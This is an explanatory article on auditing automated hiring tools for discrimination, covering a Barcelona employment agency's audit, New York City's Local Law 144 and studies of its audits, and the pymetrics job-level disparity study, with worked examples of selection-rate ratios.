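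The pattern also varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates searches returned but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so analysts shortlisted them at less than half the rate of men. In healthcare, women's share rose from search results to shortlist. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change.

Some of the inequality arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. Searches matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 a year lower than that of the vacancies matched to men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors.

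Similar shares among those hired are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem. The agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries to an employer, so there were probably few hires to compare, and a real difference among so few can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Missing people and a moving gap

The data contain no candidates aged 55 or over at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. A selection-rate ratio cannot detect this because it compares only people who are in the data. Galdón-Clavell noticed it by comparing the candidates with the official labour force survey. Older people may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. An exact zero among almost half a million entries looks more like the effect of a rule than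 of many separate decisions, but the audit could not establish the cause.

Non-binary candidates were rare, with 285 entries. Analysts shortlisted ten of these (3.51%), whereas the men's rate would have produced 34. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is little evidence of bias because even the rate for Spanish candidates would have produced only one or two.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. Halving everyone's chances would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the lower overall rate explains only part of the narrowing. If 18% and 9% are the averages for all candidates, women's rate was about 70% of men's in 2017 and about 87% in 2022.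 Analysts may have become fairer, or the mix of candidates and jobs may have changed. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate intervention.

She concludes that periodic audits are not enough and that organisations should monitor their systems continuously. Her evidence does not fully support continuous monitoring, since yearly totals were enough to reveal this trend. But a single audit would have been misleading, because it would have shown a large gap in 2017 and a small one in 2022.

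### What New York City requires

New York City requires a much simpler audit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In a worked example from the city's rules, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.98. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

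For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this can miss differences elsewhere in the score range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the published audit will not show that disparity.

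The law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit need not cover age or disability.

According to Galdón-Clavell, an audit of this kind would have found Barcelona's system non-discriminatory because it would have compared only registrations and hires. This is only partly right, because New York's rules count anyone who moves forward in the process. An auditor could therefore have calculated a ratio for shortlisting, which would have been about 0.7 in 2017. But the rules would not have required the auditor to separate full-time from part-time jobs or look for missing age groups.

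The law might not have applied to Barcelona's service. The department exempts searches of a résumé bank, where people have not applied for a specific job, and the agency's analysts search registered profiles in much the same way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even where the law applies, the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process.

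### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 of these employers that were hiring in the city at the time, the students found 14 reports, or 5%, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. An employer with a low ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because it could help someone sue for discrimination.

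For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in these audits. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

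In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Galdón-Clavell cites earlier research as showing that 96% of audits reported passing ratios, but that figure refers to individual ratios, and an audit can have a dozen passing ratios and still have a failing one.

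In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The ratio would be 1 if all 20 were women the tool selected, but 0.67 if all 20 were women it rejected (40 of 120 women selected). Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in race and sex.

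Some of the audits provide almost no information about real hiring. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors tested tools on scores from a random-number generator. Others pooled records from several employers, and 62% of audits did not identify the job. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so the annual audit could have missed a change like the one in Barcelona.

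### A tool that passes overall and fails for particular jobs

Pooling can hide serious disparities even when the data are real. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played the vendor pymetrics' online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended or rejected each applicant.

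Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest (52.5 ÷ 58.3), which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had reached the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Black applicants faced such a disparity in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. Some of these positions were popular, so they received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful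 group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced.

In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains the effect with a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. For the warehouse, the model recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones. For finance, it recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones. Overall, it recommends 120 out of 200 in both groups, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white one is 1, although the ratio for finance is 0.67.

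In the real data, after the correction, the disparities affected Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Pooling positions by occupation usually hid the disparities. Only architecture and engineering, which included very few positions, had pooled ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The study also found a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, a higher share than expected if the decisions were independent. The vendor reused each person's results for up to 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same performance.

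These findings do not prove that the employers broke the law. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would do the job. They also could not tell whether the vendor, pymetrics, could have built a less discriminatory alternative. The results do show that the vendor's efforts to remove disparities from each model during development were not enough.

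### What the Barcelona audit cannot establish

The Barcelona data include no qualifications, skills or work experience. If most of the candidates with the experience required for full-time jobs were men, analysts who judged everyone by the same standard would still have shortlisted more men. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation because analysts choose whom to match with each vacancy. This is not conclusive, because analysts might consider candidates' stated preferences when they choose.

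Education is another possible cause. Analysts shortlisted people in the more educated groups 40% to 42% less often than high-school graduates. Women made up around 60% of several of those groups but 37% of people with a secondary certificate. If employers wanted people without degrees for entry-level jobs, analysts would have shortlisted women less often even if nobody considered sex.

TalentClue gave neither the agency nor the auditors its matching rules, the weight it gives each factor or any fairness tests of its own. So neither can tell whether women were missing from search results because of the platform's ranking or the analyst's keywords. The agency could solve part of this problem itself by saving every search and asking analysts to note why they chose each person. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies also demand the vendor's documentation and test results before they buy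 a system.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Gender is reportedly missing from 24% of records, yet the audit counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave at most 3% of the 497,000 entries without a gender. The missing values may belong to a different set of records. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of only 242 candidates from outside the EU, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4%. The ratios for full-time and mid-salary jobs do follow from the published rates. However, the same person can appear in many entries, so tests that treat every entry as independent will overstate how certain the differences are.

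The auditor, Galdón-Clavell, also has a commercial interest as the founder and head of Eticas, which sells audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the company's software for complying with Local Law 144. An EU research programme funded the Barcelona audit, but Eticas would benefit if regulators required the broader and more frequent audits it recommends. Its claim that gaps between overall and detailed results are "the rule, not the exception" goes well beyond what one agency's records can support.

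### The case for counting outcomes

An outcome audit needs only each applicant's group and result. It is cheap enough to repeat every year, and a vendor can keep its code secret. The same calculation works for a résumé scanner, a set of games or a human recruiter, so a regulator can compare them, but only under stricter rules than New York's. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, although the law defines the ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, because auditors had chosen different comparison groups.

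The Barcelona and pymetrics studies support auditing by outcomes more than their criticism of existing audits suggests. Both found their main disparities by counting outcomes, without seeing how the software worked, but they counted at an earlier stage or for each kind of job instead of combining all the results. New York could require the same breakdown without asking vendors to reveal secrets. To find out why the disparities arose, an auditor would still need the search records, the candidates' qualifications and access to the tool.

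Dividing the counts into smaller groups makes the ratios less reliable, and testing hundreds of groups produces false alarms. In the pymetrics data, correcting for the number of tests reduced the share of positions with a disparity for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Bommasani and colleagues also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so a small employer might have no position large enough to test.

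Outcome data can be hard to obtain too. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing so. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right to access such data.
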